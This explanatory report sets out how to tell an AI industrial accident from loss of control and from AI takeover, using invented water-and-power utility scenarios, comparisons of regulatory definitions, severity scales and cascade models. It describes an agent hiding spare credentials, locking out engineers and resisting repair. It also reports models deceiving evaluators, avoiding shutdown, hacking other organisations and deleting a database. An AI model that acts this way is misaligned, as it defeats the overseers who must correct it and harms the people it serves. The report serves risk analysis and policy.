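# Telling an AI industrial accident from an AI takeover

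## Accident, loss of control and takeover: the terms and four questions

An AI industrial accident is serious harm caused by an AI system's failure, where people can still stop the system and repair the damage. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over decisions that people used to make, and people cannot take it back. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. All three can look the same in their first hours, so it helps to start with an example that could turn out to be an accident or a takeover.

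Imagine a regional utility that supplies water and electricity to half a million people. It has put an AI agent in charge of the software that controls its pumps and substations. One night the agent shuts down a group of services it should have left alone. Water pressure drops in some districts and others lose power.

In one version, engineers notice the problem within minutes, revoke the agent's access and restore the last good configuration from backup. A dialysis clinic has to move its patients and many other people have a difficult night, but by the next afternoon the utility is running as before, without the agent. We call this case the repaired utility.

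In the other version, which this report calls the captured utility, the engineers take the same steps, but they don't work. The agent has a second set of login credentials that nobody knew about, so revoking the first set doesn't lock it out. It overwrites the restored files and locks the engineers' accounts. Over the following weeks it decides which districts get power and when, and neither the company nor the government manages to remove it. Until the engineers act, someone in the control room could not tell the two versions apart.

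The cases are invented, but the setting is fairly ordinary. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that organisations increasingly build AI agents into mission-critical environments. It named privilege escalation, in which a program acquires more authority than anyone meant to give it, among the new risks. CISA and partner agencies also released joint guidance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as the guidance is titled, lists privileges first among the security risks particular to agents.

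### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines, instead of only answering questions. How much harm it can do depends on its abilities and on what people have connected it to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's affordances, the opportunities its surroundings offer for affecting the world, from its permissions, the actions people have authorised it to take. An agent connected to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them. At the utility, the link to the pump controllers is an affordance and the right to switch a pump off is a permission. Revoking access withdraws permissions, but it works only if the engineers' list of what the agent can do is complete, and at the captured utility the list was incomplete.

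The agent may have shut the services down because of misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Perhaps someone told it to reduce the number of fault alarms, and a pump that is off raises no alarms. The other possibility is a pure malfunction, a fault that does not come from misaligned aims. Stix and colleagues give an example from the older language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what one very rare string of letters referred to, they got an explanation of the word "distribute". This happened because the string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it, not because of a hidden aim.

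Whether malfunction or misalignment caused the first night's outage does not determine whether it ends as an accident or a takeover. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that good enough safeguards might keep even a misaligned system under control. The repaired utility may well be such a case. Stix and colleagues argue that a pure malfunction could trigger loss of control if the system already had enough access and capability. Still, a long series of countermoves against repair, as at the captured utility, is hard to explain without some aim behind it.

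Loss of control and takeover are also easy to confuse, and a small change to the story shows the difference. Suppose the agent runs as several hundred copies, one at each pumping station and substation, and a bad update makes the copies issue contradictory commands. The system for revoking access is among the services that went down, so engineers spend months driving from site to site and replacing hardware. People have lost control of the agents by any reasonable definition, but no AI has gained control of anything, since neither a person nor an AI is choosing who gets water.

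*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that humans losing control "is not predicated on AI 'gaining control'", because enough disruption can cause it. The paper defines control more broadly than most, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a utility that has switched off its AI agent and then finds that nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand has also lost control. But it has lost control of the water supply, not of the AI system, which is switched off. It seems better to keep "loss of control" for control of the AI system itself, as most of the literature does, and to describe the utility's kind of problem in plain words.

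A takeover also requires that power end up with the AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes this as "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control its human controllers. A takeover need not begin with a malfunction. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive route, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because the systems have earned their trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. If people could no longer reverse that arrangement, it would count as a takeover.

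Whether "people" have lost control depends on which people are meant. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative, so one group can have lost it while another still has it, and losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. Three days into the captured utility's trouble, the engineers have lost control of the agent, but a government that can cut the power to the agent's servers has not. At that stage, it is a loss of control for the company and a serious incident for the state. It becomes a takeover of that one utility only when nobody with any authority can reverse it.

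### What it costs to confuse them

The takeover that worries researchers would extend far beyond a single utility. On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano co-invented the technique of training AI models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Forbes Australia reported the remark that month, and Wiblin (2026) published the full lecture in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He offered no calculation and said any number would be a subjective opinion, but he felt that the chance of a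 takeover would be something like a coin flip if AI were built as fast and as easily as possible. He hoped the real figure would be much lower because the world will not go that fast, but he still called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies and found that together they make loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

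The meaning of Christiano's warnings depends heavily on how his terms are read. In September 2026 Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That month he also estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he was using the word "takeover". He probably has much the same event in mind each time. But a reader who takes "loss of control" in its loosest sense will find 15% absurdly low, since agents already ignore instructions now and then. In the Toronto lecture Christiano also said that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident". There "accident" means only that nobody intended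 the outcome, so it includes the takeover he was warning about. If he had meant an industrial accident, he would have been making a quite different prediction.

The term "loss of control" can be applied even to minor failures. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, counts a chatbot that slips past one of its guardrails as technically a loss of control event. Stix and colleagues worry that using the term this loosely leads to "crying wolf", and that people then come to see loss of control as a remote and speculative threat. If the utility's board has been told three times that the agent has "gone rogue", and each time has learned that the cause was a bad script, it will be slower to respond to a fourth report.

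The opposite habit is to treat every failure as routine. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that models in research settings already deceive evaluators and modify code to avoid shutdown. She adds that some such behaviour also appears in production systems, where people often dismiss it as "glitches". She worries that control could be lost too gradually for anyone to notice in time. Stix and colleagues don't count small, easily contained failures as loss of control, but they allow that some may be "canaries in the coal mine". At the captured utility, the second set of credentials would have been such a warning, but an engineer who found it a month earlier could have deleted it as clutter without investigating.

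A missed warning is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes money and credibility while a missed warning might be impossible to put right. But that is a poor reason to sound the alarm every time, because repeated false alarms are one way people come to miss a real one. Uuk and colleagues take a similar position, advising steady investment in the ability to test AI systems and warning against both dismissing the risk and short-term alarm.

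A wrong label also leads to the wrong response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. The accidental kind calls for something like a circuit breaker (a prepared, usually automatic mechanism that disconnects part of a system when it leaves safe limits), while the adversarial kind requires an escalating response. The managers of the repaired utility could easily have caused a worse outage than the agent did if they had assumed an adversary and shut down the whole data centre. If the managers of the captured utility assume a bug, they will keep restoring the same backup, which gives the agent more time to act.

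The same confusion arises with real events. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), a CNN report, includes reactions from a conference in Las Vegas that August. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to "doomerism" about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, expected smarter systems to have more complex intentions and "more and more ability to escape control". Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", thought the models had no idea that they were cheating: "They're just trying to complete their goals." Hinton and Goertzel could both be right, though they seem to disagree, because Goertzel is describing motives and Hinton is mostly describing abilities. A system with no ill will can be very hard to stop if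 stopping it gets in the way of its task.

### Four questions

That suggests asking less about what an AI system "wanted" and more about what happens when people try to put things right. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Does the harm stop?
2. Does the system resist?
3. Can it run without human cooperation?
4. Can people still take back control?

Harm can stop because the failure ends on its own or because people intervene from outside, as the engineers did at the repaired utility. If the harm continues regardless, that is bad news, but we can infer little about the cause from it. The several hundred quarrelling copies, for example, kept going for months without opposing anybody.

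Resistance means that the system acts to block or undo attempts to correct it. Uuk and colleagues call such a system "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that merely behaves unpredictably. One reason is that an engineer whose first repair fails on a broken system can study a fault that stays the same, whereas a system that resists may respond to the first repair by changing the problem before the second.

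The agent at the captured utility also depends on people to power, cool and repair its servers. As long as they can withhold that work, its position is weaker than it looks. They may find it hard to withhold, however, from an agent that controls who gets electricity. People who cooperate under duress still have leverage, because they could stop working, but stopping could do great harm.

The question of whether people can take back control defines a takeover, and the other three questions largely provide evidence about the answer. That answer needs to specify who could take back control and what they would have to give up to do it. A government may be able to regain control when a company's engineers can't, and going months without electricity is very different from spending a night restoring a backup.

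The list deliberately leaves out the size of the damage. If the outage at the repaired utility had come on the coldest night of the year, people might have died, perhaps many, but it would still have been an accident and not a takeover, because the engineers would have had the system back by the afternoon. An agent that has quietly given itself spare credentials and is waiting, on the other hand, has so far hurt nobody. Christiano made a related point in October 2026, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, when he said that recent incidents had done "very small-scale harms" but that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm. Stix and colleagues list as a topic for future research the scenarios in which severity (how many people a failure harms, and how badly) diverges from persistence (how hard it is to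 interrupt).

Sufficiently large damage does matter, because a disaster that kills the engineers or wrecks the grid also destroys the means of recovery. The answer to the fourth question reflects such damage.

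## How existing definitions and scales draw the line

Published definitions of loss of control differ mostly in how they treat recovery. Some apply as soon as people can't steer an AI system reliably, and others apply only when people have little hope of regaining control. A fairly small incident from 2025 illustrates the difference. A coding agent from the company Replit wiped an entire live production database, although its user had told it not to change anything. The agent didn't resist being brought back under control, and Stix and colleagues, who test two definitions on this case, consider that regaining control was simple.

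### Testing the definitions on a deleted database

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its definition of loss of control concerns people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. Read literally, the definition covers the database deletion, because a user who types "change nothing" and then has their database deleted has failed to direct the model reliably, even if they could have shut it down at any moment.

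The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report uses a much stricter definition, which applies only when AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The deletion meets neither condition. It also doesn't meet the 2026 edition's requirement that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible".

The 2025 edition's phrase "no clear path" is about whether people know how to regain control, while the 2026 edition's "extremely costly" is about what they would have to give up to do so. Suppose everyone at the captured utility agrees on a plan that would certainly work: cut power to the whole region for three months and replace every controller by hand. They have a clear path, so it is doubtful that they have lost control under the 2025 wording. Stix and colleagues noted that this wording leaves open whether a situation counts as loss of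 control if recovery is possible but very difficult and costly. Under the 2026 wording it does. That seems the better choice, since a recovery plan is of little use if its consequences are too severe to accept. But it also makes loss of control a wider category than takeover, because it includes disasters that people eventually reverse.

By contrast, the broadest of these definitions is in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It counts a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" as a loss-of-control scenario. That includes the deleted database, and probably also a chatbot that answers in French when asked for German.

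Under the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) definition, the answer depends on whether the business has a backup. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a state in which the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" outcomes that nobody wanted. If the business has a copy of its database, it can revert the deletion and has not lost control. Without a copy, the data are gone for good, and one could argue that the definition applies even though the agent is harmlessly waiting for its next instruction. Including "revert" is useful because it makes repair part of the definition, but it can also put permanent damage and a permanently uncontrollable system under the same heading.

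Stix and colleagues argue against reading the EU Code literally, because it lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", and a systemic risk needs a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. A single deleted database does not have that kind of impact. The Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives their argument some support. Under one recital, signatories who are in doubt should interpret the appendix on systemic risks in light of the probability and severity of the harm.

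This narrower reading sensibly excludes the database deletion, but it does so because the harm was small. By the same reasoning, it might exclude the captured utility, since one regional water and power company has little effect on the European market, even though people can't get that system back.

| Definition | What decides | Deleted database | Captured utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Whether the system acts against instructions | Counts | Counts |
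| EU Code, literal reading | Whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Counts | Counts |
| EU Code, systemic-risk reading | The same, plus a large effect on the EU market | Does not count | Doubtful |
| IST | Whether the operator can prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | Arguable if there is no backup | Counts |
| International report, 2025 | Whether anyone has a clear path to regaining control | Does not count | Counts once no such path is left |
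| International report, 2026 | What regaining control would cost | Does not count | Counts once the cost is extreme |

None of these definitions requires that an AI system end up in charge. Most of them would count the several hundred conflicting copies from the previous section as loss of control, even though the copies disrupted a utility for months without pursuing any goal. The definitions are therefore more useful for telling an ordinary accident from loss of control than for telling loss of control from a takeover.

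### What companies have to report

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, a state that can lead to a loss, from the loss itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes the usual view that loss of control is a hazard and a rival view that it is a harm in its own right. The choice matters for reporting because a law that requires a report as soon as people lose control, rather than only after injuries, may alert the authorities while the harm is still avoidable.

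California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of frontier AI models, mostly requires an injury before an incident counts. As Stix and colleagues note, loss of control is among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should report, but the statute counts it only if it caused death or bodily injury. The deleted database would not qualify, but the outage at the repaired utility might have if one of the dialysis patients had been harmed during the move.

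SB 53 has a separate clause for deception. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The clause can apply before anyone is harmed. But the agent at the captured utility hid its spare credentials from a customer, so the clause would not cover the agent unless it also deceived the company that built the underlying model.

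The EU has two sets of reporting duties. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Article 73 of the AI Act places the main burden on providers, the organisations that develop an AI system, have one developed for them or substantially modify one. Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened. Organisations that only use a system, such as our utility, help to identify incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, describes a parallel commitment in the Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

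The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Of the terms in these rules, "irreversible" comes closest to separating an accident from a takeover. The repaired utility was running again by the next afternoon, so its outage would not qualify as an irreversible disruption, while the captured utility's might. Irreversibility is an awkward trigger for a report, though, because people often don't know that a disruption is irreversible until they have tried to reverse it and failed.

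Another recital in the Code seems to address a related problem. According to it, the information that leads up to a serious incident is often scattered and can disappear before a company learns what has happened, so companies need to keep track of it beforehand. For the captured utility, that could mean a log showing when the second set of credentials appeared. The same recital states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which notifying the authorities doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

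### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events into three degrees of severity. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain, though doing so may take extensive resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

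They place the deleted database among the Deviations, which they don't count as loss of control. The same category includes an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. For the Bounded degree, they cite a published scenario called "CyberChain Reaction", in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and drastically slows hospitals and ports. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The scenario is roughly the captured utility on a larger scale, except that people regain control.

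The degrees came out of a literature review. The team started with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters:

1. The work had to contain a scenario, meaning either a detailed story of how events unfold or a detailed argument for how an AI system could cause a certain outcome.
2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control: the EU Code's, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, the 2025 International AI Safety Report's, or that of the Singapore Consensus, an international statement on research priorities. This left 40 scenarios.
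3. The outcome had to be concrete enough to put a price on. Half of the scenarios that passed matched an existing economic estimate, and for the other half the team made rough calculations of its own. This left 12.

Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and these are Strict. The other eight are Bounded. Two of them involve engineered pandemics, two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involves war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. None of the 12 is a Deviation, so the authors infer that "loss of control" does not refer to small events or to anything AI has caused so far.

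That inference is weaker than it looks, because the team chose works that reflect on the consequences of future AI progress, and such works rarely discuss scenarios as minor as the loss of a database. The third filter also favours some outcomes. The team acknowledges in a footnote that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

Stix and colleagues set the upper end of the Deviations at about $1.4 billion, a US government threshold adjusted for inflation. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how large a disaster must be to count as a national-level event. They chose direct losses of more than $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues used the $1 billion figure, but an agent that wrecks a utility's pumps looks more like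 an attack on physical infrastructure, for which the original threshold was $100 million.

They then converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic because the costs of the 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Every tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points. The threshold of $1.4 billion scores 62, which is the base-10 logarithm of 1.4 billion (about 9.15) divided by that of 550 trillion (about 14.74), times 100. This matches the paper's graph. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios scores about 71, so no scenario falls between the threshold and that score.

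### An outage that scores 66

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 falls into that gap, though it involved no AI. A faulty software update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, banks and hospitals around the world had to stop or improvise. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, which gives a score of about 66.

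If an AI agent had sent out the same update, the score would class the outage as a Bounded loss of control, a category for events that are supposed to be difficult to contain. But CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and nothing tried to send it out again. Many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand, which took days, but Stix and colleagues don't count repair as part of interrupting the harm. They compare interrupting it to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't include standing the fallen ones back up. By that standard, the outage was severe but not at all persistent.

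The graph can't show this because it uses one dollar figure for both axes. Every scenario gets the same score for severity and persistence, so all 12 lie on a diagonal line. The graph will therefore misplace both an expensive failure that is over in an hour and an inexpensive one that nobody can end. For example, in the month before the outage, the agent at the captured utility has acquired its spare credentials but has not yet used them. If it had caused $50,000 in overtime for puzzled staff, it would score 32 on both axes, well within the Deviations category, even though revoking its access would already fail.

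The evidence offered for the shortcut is that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises tend to cost more. This makes the shortcut reasonable for comparing two blackouts. It helps much less in comparing an outage with a hidden set of credentials, which is the kind of comparison we need to tell accidents from takeovers.

They acknowledge most of this. They call the graph experimental and its units arbitrary, and explain that they reused the figure because published scenarios rarely describe persistence in detail. They grant that the two measures are not always equivalent, but believe the measures are nearly equivalent for the 12 scenarios. They don't intend any of the boundaries to be exact, and the upper one is illustrative because they found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe in the literature. They also suggest other ways to measure severity, such as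 rating how badly each person's health has suffered on a scale from 0 to 1.

The verbal definitions are more useful than the graph because they take into account how hard an event is to contain. A takeover that leaves everyone alive is still hard to classify, though. It would be permanent, which rules out Bounded, but it need not be maximally severe, which Strict requires. The study leaves out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Estimating its economic cost would not have helped much anyway, because a world under AI rule might be quite rich.

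### Which goals people can still reach

Chin and colleagues avoid the problem with money by asking what people can still achieve. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Outcomes that are certain to happen anyway don't count as goals, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise.

In their account, staying in control requires several things at once. People must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. They must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, in a continuous loop. Their smaller goals must not work against their larger ones. They also need what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which roughly means having enough different responses for the different things that can go wrong. The engineers at the captured utility lack this variety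 because the agent can counter each of their responses, which are to revoke access, restore files and log in again.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish operational goals, which are concrete and short-term, from tactical and strategic ones, and place ideals above all three. For a utility, keeping a certain pump running tonight is an operational goal, keeping up the pressure across a district is tactical, and supplying the region for decades is strategic. The ideal might be public health. A loss at one level can spread to the levels above, but doesn't always. When the dialysis clinic moves its patients, it gives up treating them in their usual beds so that it can keep treating them.

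The paper's example is the *Titanic*. The ship would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, and probably continued its voyage. It sank because five flooded. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, "somewhat later, somewhat colder, and somewhat less happy".

We can therefore ask how far up the loss of control went, which is a better question about an accident than how much it cost. The repaired utility lost control only at the operational level, or perhaps at the tactical level in the districts that lost pressure. The loss reached the strategic level at the captured utility, because the company no longer decides whom it supplies.

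The paper also gives examples of how disruption alone could make people lose control. An AI-caused fault could take down transport or communications and prevent a government from convening, so that it still exists but can't set goals. Or AI systems could produce more small disturbances than an institution can handle. A court that can deal with one piece of fabricated evidence may not cope if AI tools let everybody fabricate evidence. People can also make things worse by overreacting. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a modest and fixable fault in an AI system that monitors a border leads to war. The government sends in a battle-ready army while it makes repairs, and the neighbouring country takes this for an act of aggression.

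These would all be serious losses, but the definition is too broad to pick out takeovers. An airline that couldn't fly on the day of the CrowdStrike outage had lost control in this sense, and according to the paper, this kind of loss of control has existed for a long time. An event would be a takeover only if people lost control at the highest levels and were also unable to set new goals and recover.

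### What a takeover takes away

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from the other end. He assumes that AI systems do acquire great power and asks in what sense this would disempower people. He distinguishes three forms:

- In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- In incapacitation, people lose the power to build decent lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food or shelter or form social connections.
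- In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The word "illegitimate" is there because power over others doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who tells the players when to train and where to stand, but with their consent and for their benefit. An AI agent that switches pumps on and off at the utility's request, and that the utility can dismiss, is in a similar position, unless it has secret credentials. Bales notes that on one view the ability to control people is domination even if nobody uses it, which would include an agent that is still waiting to use its credentials.

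The distinction between domination and incapacitation helps here because a bad enough accident can incapacitate people without dominating them. The conflicting copies left homes without water for months, but no one ruled over those homes. At the captured utility, the agent dominates the company and its customers, and incapacitates the people it cuts off. It does not disenfranchise humanity, because the future of civilisation doesn't depend on one region's pumps.

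Disenfranchisement can also occur without incapacitation, and a dollar scale would miss this kind of takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. This counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The paper's concern is the permanent loss of the mechanisms for revising the arrangement, not every case in which an AI takes over a person's task.

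Bales's categories lack that second condition. They describe the kind of power that people lose, but not for how long, so a week of domination and a thousand years of it fall into the same category. Adding the condition would bring them close to this report's definition of takeover. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems with immense power, and he regards the case for expecting that as speculative.

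### A scale for warnings

The scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose is meant for use before any of this happens. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to notice preparations for an attack. Analysts first decide what to watch for and then record what they actually see. For AI the authors chose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Above a baseline of no observations at all, there are five warning levels:

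1. The indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
2. Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
3. Incidents in real use form consistent patterns, or two or more indicators appear in the same system.
4. Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators come together in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm has occurred.
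5. Control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrections don't work, and the harm is large-scale.

The levels combine these signs with "and/or", so assigning a level takes judgement more than counting. The paper takes no position on which level the world has reached, but it states that all seven indicators have appeared in production deployments as well as in research, which would seem to put the world at Level 2 at least.

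For most of its range, the scale measures how much evidence there is of worrying behaviour and how widely it has spread, so it is a poor tool for grading disasters. The CrowdStrike outage would not register, even if an AI agent had caused it through a simple bug. The agent with the spare credentials does register, because it has acquired access without authorisation and is concealing it. Two indicators in one system are enough for Level 3, while the financial damage is still close to nothing.

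The scheme also has a threshold beyond which people can't return a system to a safe state "without destructive measures". Below it, timely intervention through established safety mechanisms can still prevent escalation. This resembles the 2026 International AI Safety Report's emphasis on cost but is more specific about what the cost is, since people can still stop the system but have to destroy something to do it. At the captured utility, that might mean wrecking the control hardware, which would be very expensive but would still fix the problem. It becomes a takeover when even destructive measures no longer work or nobody is in a position to take them.

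A warning may come too late for anyone to contain the problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that by Level 4 the systems in question may already be in use on a large scale, and that AI systems act faster than people can respond.

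## What makes a failure self-limiting

When a failure moves faster than people can respond, a lot depends on whether it will stop by itself. A failure is self-limiting if its own progress removes something it needs to continue. It is containable if it would continue when left alone but people can stop it from outside. The two are easy to confuse, since a failure that ends without anyone intervening at the time may still have ended because of something people did years earlier.

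### Four kinds of failure

A failure can end because it runs out of things to act on, as a grass fire does when the grass is gone. Suppose the utility's agent is trying to reduce fault alarms and switches off every pump that raises one. The failure ends when there are no pumps left to switch off, and by then nobody has any water.

A failure can also disable its own cause. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an example called "bursting", which engineers met when they began to use adaptive controllers. Such a controller keeps adjusting its internal model of the machine it runs. While the machine runs smoothly, the data vary too little to keep the model accurate, so the model slowly drifts until the machine begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the varied data the controller needs to correct its model, and the machine settles down. This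 ends each burst but doesn't prevent the next one. An agent that shut down its own servers would also disable the cause of its failure.

Other failures stop only when people intervene. The several hundred agents that sent contradictory commands to the utility's pumps would have kept doing so if engineers hadn't replaced the hardware, because the agents hadn't run out of pumps or broken themselves.

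Finally, a failure can renew itself without any intelligence behind it. For example, faulty settings might get into the utility's nightly backup. The engineers wipe the system, restore the backup, and have the same fault again by morning. People can still end this failure, but until they find its source, each repair only interrupts it.

A failure is self-limiting in the strict sense only if it exhausts what sustains it or disables its own cause. A fault that blows a fuse when nobody is around may look self-limiting, but someone chose and installed the fuse, so it seems more accurate to say that people contained the fault in advance. The distinction matters when we connect an AI agent to a system that has no fuse, because the same fault would continue there.

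### How far a cascade spreads

In a cascade, failures trigger other failures. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) models blackouts as a branching process, which epidemiologists also use to model outbreaks. Each "parent" outage triggers a random number of "children", which become parents in turn, and the cascade ends when a generation has no children. The most important quantity is R, the average number of children per parent.

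Suppose one substation fails. On average it brings down R others, those bring down R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the generations shrink, and the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average cascade has 5 failures when R = 0.8, 20 when R = 0.95, and 100 when R = 0.99. All these cascades are certain to die out. But nobody could tell an R of 0.95 from 0.99 by looking at a single failure, even though the average cascade is five times as large at 0.99.

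The average also hides a lot of variation. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018), a guide to the mathematics of epidemics, has an example in which R is 0.9 because three patients in ten infect three people each and the other seven infect nobody. The formula gives an average of 10 cases per outbreak, yet 70% of outbreaks end with the first patient. A utility whose faults spread with the same odds could see several in a row fail to spread and wrongly conclude that its network doesn't cascade.

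Above 1 the sum grows without limit, so the formula no longer applies. A cascade can still die out early by luck. Take R = 2, and let each patient infect three people with probability 2/3 and nobody with probability 1/3. Call the chance that an outbreak dies out α. It dies out if the first patient infects nobody, or if the patient infects three people and all three of the resulting chains die out:

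α = 1/3 + (2/3) × α³

The equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, and the primer proves that the smaller one is correct. Here it is about 0.37, so more than a third of these outbreaks die out even though the average patient infects two people.

The rest grow until they run short of people to infect. By the primer's formula, an epidemic with R = 2 reaches about 80% of the population if everyone is equally susceptible and survivors become immune. Such an epidemic is still self-limiting in the strict sense. A cascade of equipment failures can also end only because there is hardly anything left to fail, and the failed equipment may include what people needed for repairs.

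*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) applies the same reasoning to electricity. When R is above 1, blackout sizes have two peaks, one for small blackouts and one for very large ones. When R is exactly 1, they follow a power law, so huge blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Some researchers conjecture that power grids move towards this point on their own, although it isn't clear how. One possible reason is that companies use up their spare capacity for as long as nothing goes wrong.

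Counting only one kind of failure can also lead to an underestimate of R. Qi and colleagues simulated blackouts on a standard test network and tracked three effects together: lost lines, customers cut off and isolated parts of the grid. The network was closer to the critical point than it appeared when they treated each effect separately. At our utility, suppose each power failure causes on average 0.6 further power failures and 0.3 water failures, and each water failure causes 0.6 further water failures and 0.3 power failures. Electrical engineers who count only power failures would estimate R at 0.6 and expect an average of 2.5 failures in total. When both kinds are counted, R is 0.9 and the average total is 10.

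The model's biggest simplification is that R stays constant. In an epidemic that burns out, the effective R falls as people become immune. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay named after Nancy Leveson's book, describes AI loss of control as a vicious cycle in which R would rise instead. An AI system can act on the people and tools meant to oversee it. If an agent tampers with its logs, its overseers see less, and its next breach is harder to catch. So we can't conclude much from a low R on the first day unless we also know whether R is rising or falling.

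### Normal accidents

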